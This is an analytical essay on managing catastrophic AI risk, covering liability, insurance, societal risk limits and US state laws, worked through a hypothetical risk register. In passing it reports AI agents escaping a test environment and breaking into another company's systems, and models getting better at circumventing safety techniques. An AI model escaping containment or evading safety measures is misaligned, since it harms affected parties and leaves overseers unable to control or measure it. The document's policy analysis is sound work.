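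The cap also affects which safeguards are worth buying. Suppose better monitoring would halve the probability of B at a cost of $100 million a year. It would reduce society's expected losses by $500 million a year but the company's by only $2.5 million.

The company has even less financial reason to pay for measures that make an attack less deadly. If faster detection of outbreaks cut deaths from 1 million to 10,000, the loss would fall from $10 trillion to $100 billion. That is still twice the company's assets, so the company would save nothing.

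A person or company is judgment-proof if it doesn't have enough assets to pay for the harm it causes. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell showed that judgment-proof parties have too little reason to take care or to avoid dangerous activities. They also have too little reason to buy liability insurance, since they would be paying to cover debts they could otherwise escape. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence of the effect.

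Trout also describes a complication that the economist Randolph Beard pointed out. After an accident, victims can't collect money that the company has already spent on safety, so they in effect subsidise the safety measures. For B, the subsidy is negligible. If the company spends an extra $10 million, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the money would otherwise have gone to victims that year, so the expected subsidy is $1,000.

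The $5 million figure assumes that the victims would win in court. They would have to prove that the company's model contributed to the attack, and the attacker might have used several models or destroyed the records. If the victims had a one in five chance of proving it, the company's expected loss from lawsuits would fall to $1 million a year, and the gap would grow from 200 times to 1,000 times. Trout doubts that, without significant changes to liability law, courts would hold developers liable for various harms that arise when many AI agents interact, because causation is so difficult to attribute.

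In the worst form of C, human extinction, nobody would be alive to sue the company. Its shareholders would die, but a calculation of corporate losses would include only the loss of the company.

### Whether society's losses return to the company

*Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) argues that companies can benefit from assessing catastrophic risks, because a large impact on society could indirectly harm a company through its reputation, sales or liabilities.

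This is a good argument for putting B on the register, and it may be enough for smaller disasters. An attack that did $10 billion of damage could cost the example company $10 billion in compensation and more in lost sales. But both losses reduce the value of the same company, so once B has wiped out that value, a ruined reputation can't add to the company's loss.

Damage to reputation can also spread between companies. In the prospectus it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned that a significant incident involving any frontier AI could hurt its business (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Each developer therefore has a reason to want its rivals to be careful, but less reason to be careful itself, because its rivals share the benefit and their mistakes could still hurt it. Trout calls this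 a collective action problem and compares it to the effect of the Three Mile Island accident on nuclear power.

Another reply is that frontier developers are now valuable enough to have a great deal to lose. Trout examined this by asking which of them could pay an unexpected $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Using figures from mid-2025, he found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, but many startups probably could not. He was unsure about OpenAI, and thought Anthropic might be able to raise the money from investors.

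Some of those figures are already out of date. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand by the time of its filing. Trout's conclusion that other problems matter more than judgment-proofness therefore looks even stronger for a loss of $20 billion, but the loss in B is 500 times as large.

If the example company were worth $2 trillion, its owners' expected loss from B would be $200 million a year, and the gap would shrink from a factor of 200 to a factor of five. The monitoring that halves the probability of B would then save them $100 million a year, which is what it costs. So the reply has some force. However, much of a $2 trillion valuation would consist of expected future profits, which could vanish after an attack. The prospect of losing those profits might deter the owners, but victims couldn't collect them as compensation.

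### Objectives other than money

The people who run AI companies may care about more than the value of their shares. Trout doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of a major accident. Founders who fear a catastrophe might give up a lot to prevent one, but they have a strong reason to race if they also believe that the first company to build a far more capable AI will decide humanity's future.

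Hired managers have a different problem, because they usually stay for only a few years. A chief executive who serves for five years has about a 99.95% chance of leaving before B happens, whatever they spend on preventing it.

A company can also make public safety one of its objectives, as ISO 31000 allows. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, a legal form for companies that pledge to balance shareholders' interests with the public good. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain how this form differs from an ordinary company. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, he offered so much that refusing would have breached their duties to shareholders. A public benefit charter is supposed to prevent that situation.

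The charter permits a board to give up profit for safety but does not specify how much. Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic's arrangements leave it wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. A board could count B as a loss of $10 trillion, $50 billion or anything in between and still claim to be balancing the two interests. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the real test would come when the public benefit becomes costly.

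A company can also revise the tolerance it sets for itself. Anthropic had committed in its Responsible Scaling Policy to reduce the absolute risk from its models to acceptable levels, regardless of what other developers did. It changed this approach in the third version of the policy, arguing that the overall risk depends on several developers. The reasoning may be sound, since one company's restraint could achieve little if a rival releases a similar model. But the change means that outsiders can't rely on a company to keep a voluntary limit when it puts the company at a competitive disadvantage.

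A clear practical advantage of enterprise risk management is that a board can give a risk an owner and a budget. A hazard analysis might show that nobody has the authority to withdraw a dangerous model, but only directors or executives can grant that authority. The size of the budget still depends on whose losses the board counts. If it counts only the company's, it has no financial reason to spend more than $5 million a year on B, even to eliminate the risk.

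A board that wants to take B seriously should therefore express its risk tolerance as a maximum probability of mass deaths rather than a maximum loss to the company. That limit would not depend on the company's assets.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's S-1, the prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, is a rare public example of a frontier developer describing catastrophe as a risk to its business. Ortutay reports that risk factors take up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing.

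Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also disclosed several problems that bear on C. Its models write a growing share of its code and do some of its safety research, so misaligned behaviour could undermine that research or introduce weaknesses into future models. The models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, and Anthropic said its ability to measure their alignment may decline as a result.

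Anthropic told investors that its success depends largely on developing the best models, and that the models' capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, sees a tension here that could grow as shareholders press the company to stay ahead of its competitors.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing's risk section covers how AI could harm Anthropic's shareholders but not how its products could harm everyone else. He found one passing mention of over-reliance on AI and none of deskilling. He proposes that Anthropic also file a "Public Risk Statement". Chakravorti has an interest in this kind of reporting because he runs a register of 103 AI risks that records who bore the losses, but the proposal is sensible.

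His objection applies to prospectuses in general more than to Anthropic, because they are meant to tell investors what could reduce the value of their shares. A reviewer should not treat one as a safety assessment. The length of the risk section is also poor evidence of how seriously the board takes each risk, because companies have a legal incentive to disclose anything investors might later sue over. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

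### How insurers treat AI

Anthropic also told investors that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and possibly of the whole insurance industry. Its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as quoted in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026). Insurance had already failed to cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

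When Trout reviewed the market in 2025, brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, such as those from false output or copyright violations. But few policies mentioned AI, so insurers could dispute claims. Trout thought existing policies almost certainly excluded losses from warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. A company could therefore probably insure against much of A at the time, but not against B.

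Coverage for ordinary AI losses has since become less certain. US state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. More than 60 insurers filed for exclusions in 2026. An approved exclusion allows but does not require an insurer to remove AI coverage from a policy, so the effects will depend on how many insurers do so when customers renew.

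CSIS argues that generative AI fails three standard tests of whether a risk is insurable. The maximum possible loss is too large, insurers don't know how often losses will occur, and they can't see how customers use and control their AI systems. A fault in one widely used model could also cause thousands of claims at once, so insurers couldn't rely on spreading risk among unrelated customers as they usually do. The data call that Carpenter and colleagues propose could help with estimates of the losses.

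Some insurers offer explicit AI coverage. CFC added it to seven types of policy in June 2026, and Munich Re has evaluated a mortgage-screening tool and insures its performance. These specialised policies pay out at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI's total coverage is reportedly about $300 million. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (October 2025) cited a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits.

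All these amounts are tiny beside the $10 trillion loss in B:

| Source of money | Amount | Share of the loss in B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest specialised AI policies | $50 million | 0.0005% |
| OpenAI's reported coverage | $300 million | 0.003% |
| Trout's estimate of the most that insurers will cover for one company | $20 billion | 0.2% |
| The example company's assets | $50 billion | 0.5% |
| Surplus of all US property and casualty insurers, as cited by Trout | $1.1 trillion | 11% |

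### Making developers pay for the rest

Requiring developers to buy insurance is a common remedy for judgment-proofness. If an insurer could cover all of B, it would have to charge the company about $1 billion a year, plus its own costs and profit. Monitoring that halved the risk would then save the company about $500 million a year in premiums, if the insurer could verify the improvement. The company would therefore have the right incentive every year, even before any attack occurred.

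But an insurer can go bankrupt too. If it can pay only $20 billion, the fair premium for B is $2 million a year. Adding that to the company's own expected loss of $5 million gives $7 million, and society's loss is still about 140 times as large. Insurance also creates moral hazard, meaning people take less care when someone else will pay.

Trout argues that insurers could still make developers safer by inspecting them, setting conditions for coverage and paying for research that benefits the whole industry. LawAI, a research institute, makes a similar point using the example of fire insurance. A homeowner gains little from protecting the neighbours' houses, but a company that insures the whole street benefits from protecting every house.

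Trout recommends a narrow requirement to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialised insurer that developers own jointly. He would not let a developer meet it through a pure captive, an insurer that the developer owns and that covers only that developer. He works for a company that underwrites AI risks and so could gain from such a requirement, although he gives examples of insurers that failed to reduce harm.

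The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a different remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts can't collect damages after an extinction, and they can collect only a fraction of the damages after an event like B. Weil would have them award punitive damages in smaller cases that revealed the same danger. A developer whose model caused a modest accident would pay for that harm and also for having risked one too large to compensate.

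In the example, the company escapes $995 million of B's expected annual loss. If smaller attacks that reveal the same danger happen once every ten years on average, punitive damages of $9.95 billion for each would make up the difference. But if they happen once a century, the damages would have to be $99.5 billion, about twice what the company owns. The method therefore works only if these smaller attacks happen at least about once every 50 years, and it doesn't work for a catastrophe that comes without warning.

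Courts would also have to agree on the probability of the catastrophe. For C, with one warning every ten years, the correct award could be from about $100 million to about $1 trillion. US courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. Legislators could change some of these rules but not the constitutional limit. A company that faced a $10 billion penalty for a small accident would also have a strong reason to hide the accident.

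Remedies that rely on lawsuits work only if legislators keep those lawsuits possible. Anthropic (2026) has argued that complying with a federal regime for advanced AI should not by itself protect a developer from liability under state law.

The US nuclear industry has a third arrangement, under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each operator of a large reactor buys private insurance, with coverage of $500 million per site in 2024. If an accident costs more than that, all the operators contribute up to about $166 million for each of their reactors. Together the two layers provide roughly $16 billion. The operators' liability stops there, and Congress decides what to do about any further losses.

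CSIS recommends preparing a similar federal backstop for AI catastrophes. The shared layer is the most attractive part for AI, because developers that might have to pay for one another's accidents would have a reason to check one another's safety. But there are far fewer frontier developers than nuclear reactors. Ten developers contributing $5 billion each would raise $50 billion, or 0.5% of the loss in B.

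A legal limit on liability could also weaken the incentive. If a law copied the nuclear limit of $16 billion and a developer had to pay all of it, the developer's expected loss from B would be $1.6 million a year, less than the $5 million the example company already faces. The government would be subsidizing developers unless it charged them for the risk above the limit, as Trout has proposed elsewhere. At the probability in the register, the charge for B would be almost $1 billion a year, and the government would first have to defend that probability against developers with a strong interest in a lower one.

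## Setting limits on the risk to society

In older industries, regulators often decide how much risk a company may impose on other people, and the company's own risk tolerance matters only within those limits. The main laws and company policies on frontier AI models describe which harms would count as a catastrophe, and some specify how large the harm must be, but none yet sets a maximum acceptable probability.

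### Individual and societal limits

An individual risk limit caps one person's chance of being killed in a year, while a societal risk limit caps the chance that a single event kills many people. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that many regulators set the individual limit at 1 in a million per year.

Entry B in the example register, the AI-assisted attack, would fall well below an individual limit. Its expected toll is 100 deaths a year, or about a 1 in 80 million annual chance of death for each of the world's 8 billion people. Individual risk is the same whether the victims die separately or all at once, so regulators need a societal limit as well.

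Regulators usually draw the limit on societal risk on an F-N diagram. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the annual frequency of accidents that kill N people or more. The limit slopes downwards, so the deadlier an accident would be, the less often the regulator will tolerate it. In the common version that Risktec's *Societal risk criteria* describes, two lines divide the diagram into three regions. Risks above the upper line are intolerable, and those below the lower line are broadly acceptable. Between the lines, a company must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

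In practice, that usually means the company keeps adding safeguards until the cost of another would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The monitoring that halves the probability of B would easily pass this test, because it saves society five times what it costs.

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) proposed a limit on the risk to society from a single industrial site. Under this limit, the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people counts as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year.

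This criterion is less strict than it sounds. The safety consultants Burnup and Smith point out that HSE defines clear boundaries for individual risk but offers only guidance on societal risk. HSE once estimated that about 50 of some 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded the criterion. According to its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, HSE's policy is not to force companies to reduce purely societal risks.

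### Extending the limit to a million deaths

HSE's criterion is a single point on the F-N diagram. The simplest way to extend it is in proportion, so that F × N stays constant:

50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01

For a million deaths, the limit is then 0.01 ÷ 1,000,000, or 1 in 100 million per year. B's probability is 1 in 10,000, which is 10,000 times the limit.

If entry C, loss of control, also killed a million people, it would exceed the limit by a factor of between 100 and a million. Two reviewers who chose the highest and lowest estimates in the disputed range for C could therefore agree that the risk is intolerable, even though they would rank it at opposite ends of the register.

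A regulator could also draw a steeper line, which Risktec describes as a way to add extra aversion to accidents with many deaths. If F × N² stayed constant instead, the limit for a million deaths would be 1 in 2 trillion per year, and B would exceed it by a factor of 200 million.

Extending HSE's criterion to frontier models is questionable because HSE wrote it for one industrial site, and a frontier model has no obvious equivalent of a site. The limit could apply to one model, one company or the whole industry. If ten developers were each exactly at a limit of 1 in 100 million, their total risk would be 1 in 10 million. The same problem exists for industrial sites. If all 1,400 of Britain's major hazard sites were exactly at HSE's limit, the country could expect an accident with 50 or more deaths about every three and a half years.

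A million deaths is also 20,000 times as many as HSE's 50, and a rule for chemical plants may not suit pandemics. The benefits differ too, and Koessler and colleagues note that regulators can justify a looser limit for an activity with greater benefits. Maritime regulators have estimated benefits from company revenue, but this would work poorly for AI because revenue may not reflect advances in basic science.

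Regulators also set widely different limits. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. Such accidents were unacceptable above a probability of 1 in 10,000 per year under a UK limit for transporting dangerous substances, and above 1 in a billion under a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels. Scaled in proportion to a million deaths, these limits become 1 in 10 million and 1 in a trillion.

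B is 1,000 times even the looser of the two limits. If half of the attackers would have succeeded without AI, B is still 500 times that limit. A regulator could therefore reject HSE's figure and most of the reasoning behind the extension and still find B intolerable. The extension is much less useful for a risk only two or three times the limit, because whether the risk is tolerable would then depend on which limit the regulator chose.

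### What current rules count as a catastrophe

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

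The model must also do at least one of three things: give expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California Assembly analysis.

California and HSE arrived at almost the same number of deaths, but only HSE attached a frequency to it. In California, one developer could therefore treat a 1 in 10,000 chance as material while another dismissed it.

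New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An amendment in March 2026 aligned several of its key definitions with California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, found that California, New York and Illinois use identical definitions of the incidents that developers must report, including the 50-person and $1 billion figures. Developers in California and New York must also publish how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Each company therefore sets its own limit on the risk of a catastrophe that the states have defined.

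The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers similar freedom. Signatories write their own criteria for accepting systemic risks, based at least partly on what a model can do, and agree not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable.

According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also use capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and deployment controls.

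| Rule | Harm it counts | Size | Maximum probability | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Death, serious injury and property damage from CBRN weapons, unsupervised crimes or evasion of control | More than 50 people or more than $1 billion, in a single incident | None | Accumulated societal-scale harm, and sudden harm from ordinary failures |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Closely follows SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | None | Same as SB 53 |
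| EU code of practice | Harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It names CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation | No figure | None; developers write their own criteria | No kind entirely, but most accumulated harm is outside the four named risks |
| OpenAI (2025 edition) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | None | Most accumulated societal-scale harm; covers loss of control only partly |
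| Anthropic (third version, 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated AI research | No single figure | None | Most accumulated societal-scale harm |
| Google DeepMind (2025 edition) | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misaligned AI | "Severe" harm, with no figure | None | Most accumulated societal-scale harm, apart from manipulation |

A biological attack like entry B would count under every rule in the table. Entry A, everyday bad advice, costs people $1 billion a year, but it would not count under any of the rules that give a figure because each instance costs only $1,000.

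SB 53's list of three behaviours leaves less obvious gaps. It omits a fault at an AI supplier that stops payments at dozens of banks and costs them $5 billion, because the model would not have helped with a weapon, committed a crime or evaded anyone's control. The law also seems to leave out a cyberattack in which a criminal closely directs the model, even if it kills hundreds of people, because the cyberattack clause covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight.

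### Harm without a single incident

Like California, HSE focuses on sudden disasters. *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes guidance that describes societal risk as "large numbers of people being killed in one go". This description fits explosions and engineered pandemics, but it misses deaths that occur a few at a time.

Suppose doctors across a country come to rely on an AI system, lose some of their skill and miss more cancers as a result. If this causes 1,000 extra deaths a year among 100 million patients, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover those deaths, because no single incident kills more than 50 people.

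An individual risk limit would cover the missed cancers, which pass the societal limit. Each patient's extra risk of death is 1 in 100,000 per year, ten times the common individual limit of 1 in a million. The societal limit is still needed for B, which passes the individual one. A legislature that wanted to include accumulated deaths could add an annual limit to its single-incident test, although investigators would need good health statistics to detect a breach.

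Neither limit covers a loss of trust in elections or a gradual loss of human influence, because these can happen without any deaths. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) use a much broader definition in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. They include inequality, economic loss, unwelcome changes to social values, and severe harm to public safety and human rights, whether the harm comes from one event or a chain of smaller ones. They argue that a narrow focus on dangerous capabilities lets developers avoid accountability for slow damage to society.

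This breadth makes it harder to achieve something else Raman and colleagues want, which is thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same answer. Evaluators could probably agree on whether 50 people had died, but it is hard to see how they would agree on whether a change in values was unwelcome.

### Why developers limit capabilities instead of risk

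A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. Legislators also use compute thresholds, based on the amount of computation used in training. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

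Koessler and colleagues see computation and capability as stand-ins for risk, with capability the better of the two. Computation is easy to measure, even before training begins, but it is only weakly related to danger, so they would use it only to decide which models need closer scrutiny. Developers can test a model's capabilities, but the risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can get access to it, and how well society can defend itself.

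A 2024 paper found that developers mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was. This can make a capability threshold too strict, because people who would misuse a dangerous capability may never get access to it. It can also make the threshold too lax, if the safeguards it triggers leave the risk too high. A developer can't tell whether its threshold is too strict or too lax without estimating the risk.

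Risk thresholds have several advantages. They directly concern harm to society, and they can use the same units for biological attacks and cyberattacks, which helps a company divide its safety budget consistently. Developers remain free to find cheaper or better safeguards. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to accept whatever risk it later estimates.

But the company can still adjust the estimate. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that a risk threshold gives developers a reason to produce low figures, and suggest having different assessors estimate different steps of an attack, which would make it harder for one person to steer the total. However, even if each assessor gave an honest figure for one step of the chain for B, it could be that nobody checked whether the monitoring fails along with the safeguards.

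Some critics object that AI, like electricity, has too many uses for its makers to answer for all the consequences. Koessler and colleagues would still set a limit, but would specify which harms it covers. They consider limits most justified where a single event could cause large-scale harm and no other company stands between the developer and the harm. Disagreement about how much to value a life or how cautious to be also makes limits harder to set. Koessler and colleagues reply that developers already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a model.

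"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" urges caution mainly because risk estimates are unreliable. It recommends that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to release.

The chain for B shows how this could work. Suppose a regulator sets the limit at 1 in 100 million per year. The company estimates a 10% chance that a capable attacker seeks the model's help, and a 2% chance that monitoring and the authorities then fail to stop the attack. The chance that the safeguards fail and the model gives useful help can therefore be no higher than:

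1/100,000,000 ÷ (0.1 × 0.02) = 1/200,000

The company's current figure is 5%, which is 10,000 times too high. To show with 95% confidence, through testing alone, that the figure is no higher than 1 in 200,000, the company would have to run about 600,000 independent attempts to get past the safeguards, and all of them would have to fail. Real attackers could also use methods that the testers had not tried.

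The company would do better to set its capability threshold at the point where a model can first give useful help, and not to rely on safeguards to justify releasing a model above that point. The engineers would then have to measure what the model can do, which is much easier than proving that its safeguards almost never fail. If the regulator had chosen 1 in 10,000 instead, the existing safeguards would have been just good enough. The capability threshold therefore depends heavily on a limit that no government has yet set.

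Regulators also have to specify which scenarios share a limit. US regulators once had separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast during a rocket launch. They replaced these with one limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined, which kept the total about the same. A combined limit would stop a company from getting ten times the allowance by splitting B into ten kinds of attack.

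### Leaving a margin of safety

Raman and colleagues, of the University of California, Berkeley, call for "good, not perfect" capability thresholds, set conservatively because reliable data may become available only after harm has occurred. They want developers to act when a model substantially increases a risk, before the increase becomes severe.

For models whose weights anyone can download, they suggest a threshold about halfway to the ability of a human expert, because a developer can't recall downloaded copies the way it can withdraw a model it hosts. They also want some thresholds to apply regardless of safeguards, since users had found ways to bypass or remove nearly all of them.

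A developer could compare a threshold with its best estimate of how much a model helps an attacker, or with the upper end of the plausible range. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. If the threshold were a doubling, the model would pass on the best estimate but fail on the upper end. Raman and colleagues would treat that overlap as a reason to run a larger study. This is one of their most practical suggestions, and it seems right for a catastrophic risk, because otherwise a small, inconclusive trial could count as evidence of safety.

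Their definition of a "substantial" increase as one greater than detectable is less convincing, because what researchers can detect depends on the size of the study. A trial with 100,000 participants could detect a trivial effect, while one as small as Hong and colleagues' could easily miss a doubling. A developer that wanted to stay below the threshold could run smaller trials. Fixing the threshold in advance, for example at a doubling, would prevent this.

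Raman and colleagues also warn against judging each new model only by how much it adds to the risk from existing ones. If ten successive models each raise the risk by 10%, each increase looks modest, but the total risk becomes about 2.6 times as high. Koessler and colleagues similarly worry about counting competitors' future models in the baseline, because each company could then justify acting recklessly by predicting that its competitors will do the same.

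SB 53 guards against part of this problem by excluding information only if people can already find it in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a rival's chatbot, to show that its model adds no risk.

The two groups largely agree on who should set the limits. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice. Raman and colleagues, who do not draw the final red lines themselves, want governments to decide what severity of harm is acceptable and developers to keep their models below that level.

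### How California's law is working

SB 53 does more to gather information about risk than to limit risk. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, explains that California trusts developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. Lawmakers can then use the evidence to write better rules. Singer and colleagues consider the law a critical first step and note that it has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois.

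So far, California's SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on checking what they do. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from a campaign group, objected that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement would depend on whistleblowers, news reports and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. Mission Local reported that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing in August 2026 that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. Developers send summaries of the risks from their internal use of models to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, but the summaries are confidential, so outside reviewers can't compare them with a limit of their own.

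The amount of harm required by the law's definition has also affected which incidents the state hears about. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A state official told the August hearing that the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for a mandatory report. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, and the fourth requires a model to deceive in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A threshold of 50 deaths or injuries is far too high for deciding when a regulator should first learn of a danger, though it may be sensible for defining a catastrophe.

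OpenAI itself then asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Singer and colleagues recommend evaluating models better, reporting serious incidents more fully and preparing for AI that fully automates AI research.

In November 2026 the state published recommendations that go further. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists baseline standards set by the state rather than the companies, independent testing throughout a model's development and use, and a power to cap AI systems that design their own successors. These would bring California's regulation of AI much closer to HSE's regulation of industrial sites.

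The announcement does not include a maximum probability of catastrophe. California could add one to its existing definition, as HSE did for accidents that kill 50 people, and require developers to show which capability thresholds and safeguards would keep their risk below it. The estimates would be rough at first, but B is 1,000 times even the loosest of the extended limits, and a regulator would not need a precise estimate to identify a risk that far above the limit.

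## Deciding whether to stop, and learning from near misses

A developer with no legal limit on the probability of a catastrophe still has to decide when a risk is bad enough to stop work. The AI RMF has one sentence on this. NIST says that when a system's level of risk is unacceptable, organisations should safely stop developing and deploying it until they can manage the risks sufficiently. It gives three examples of an unacceptable level: significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already occurring, or "catastrophic risks are present".

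### When a catastrophic risk is "present"

If NIST's wording is read literally, a catastrophic risk is present whenever a catastrophe is possible. Entry B in the example register, the AI-assisted attack, has a probability of 1 in 10,000 per year, but under this reading the risk would still be present at 1 in a trillion. No developer can show that the probability for its model is zero, so following the literal reading would halt all frontier work. NIST probably didn't intend this, because the same section warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive.

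Alternatively, a catastrophic risk counts only if its level is unacceptable. This makes the sentence workable but nearly circular. Organisations should stop when the risk is unacceptable, but each decides what is unacceptable by setting its own risk tolerance. Similarly, a company can restart when it can manage the risks "sufficiently", but it
decides what is sufficient.

The sentence is still useful. It covers development as well as deployment, which matters for loss of control (entry C) because that could begin during training. It also lets a company stop before anyone is hurt. A reviewer can ask a developer what probability of B would make it stop, and a developer with no answer isn't really following the sentence.

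### Four rules for the same decision

Suppose the example company has a new model that would be worth $3 billion a year to society after subtracting the cost of entry A, everyday bad advice. The company's profit makes up $1 billion of this. It can release the model with its current safeguards, release it with the extra monitoring, which costs $100 million a year and halves the probability of B, or hold it back.

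Under the rule of least expected loss, the company adds up everyone's gains and losses and chooses the option with the best total. This rule fits the harm-based framing because strangers' losses count in full. With the present safeguards, B's expected loss of $1 billion leaves a net benefit of $2 billion a year. Releasing the model with the monitoring raises the net benefit to $2.4 billion, and holding it back has a net benefit of zero, so the company releases it with the monitoring.

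In the enterprise framing, the company only has to stay within its own risk appetite. If the board accepts an expected loss to the company of up to $100 million a year from any one risk, B, at $5 million, is well within the limit. The company can release the model without buying the monitoring.

Safety engineers using the hazard-based framing would first ask whether the risk is below a societal limit, and then reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. B is 10,000 times the limit extended from HSE's criterion, and the monitoring would only bring it down to 5,000 times. The company has to hold the model back until it has much better safeguards, however valuable the model is.

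The last rule, often called maximin, is to avoid the worst case. The company compares the worst outcome of each option and picks the least bad. Releasing the model could lead to a million deaths, while holding it back costs $3 billion a year, so the company holds it back. This rule is the closest to the harm-based framing because the company decides by ranking outcomes by severity. But the rule no longer favours holding the model back if an attacker could succeed with a rival's model, or with no AI at all, because a million people could then die under every option.

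| Rule | Framing | Decision on B | Decision on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least expected loss | Harm-based | Release with monitoring | Hold back if C is likelier than about 1 in 4,200 per year |
| Company appetite | Enterprise | Release without monitoring | Hold back if C is likelier than 1 in 500 per year |
| Reasonably practicable, below a societal limit | Hazard-based | Hold back | Hold back |
| Avoiding the worst case | Harm-based | Hold back | Hold back |

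The two rules that depend on expected loss don't give a clear decision, because estimates of C's probability run from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 per year. At a loss of $10 trillion, C's expected loss cancels the $2.4 billion net benefit if its probability is about 1 in 4,200 per year. Two reviewers can therefore apply the same rule correctly and reach opposite decisions. The company's risk appetite has the same problem, but its threshold is a higher probability.

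The societal limit avoids this problem if C would kill at least a million people, because even the lowest estimate then exceeds the limit. That makes it the most practical of the four rules for C. However, it could also stop a model with enormous benefits, unless the regulator considers benefits when setting the limit.

In *Maximin* (2020), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that avoiding the worst case is usually a bad rule for regulators, because it can sacrifice large benefits to prevent something very unlikely. He thinks it can make sense under any of four conditions:

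- The worst case is very bad and not improbable.
- The worst case is improbable but so bad that its expected loss justifies preventing it.
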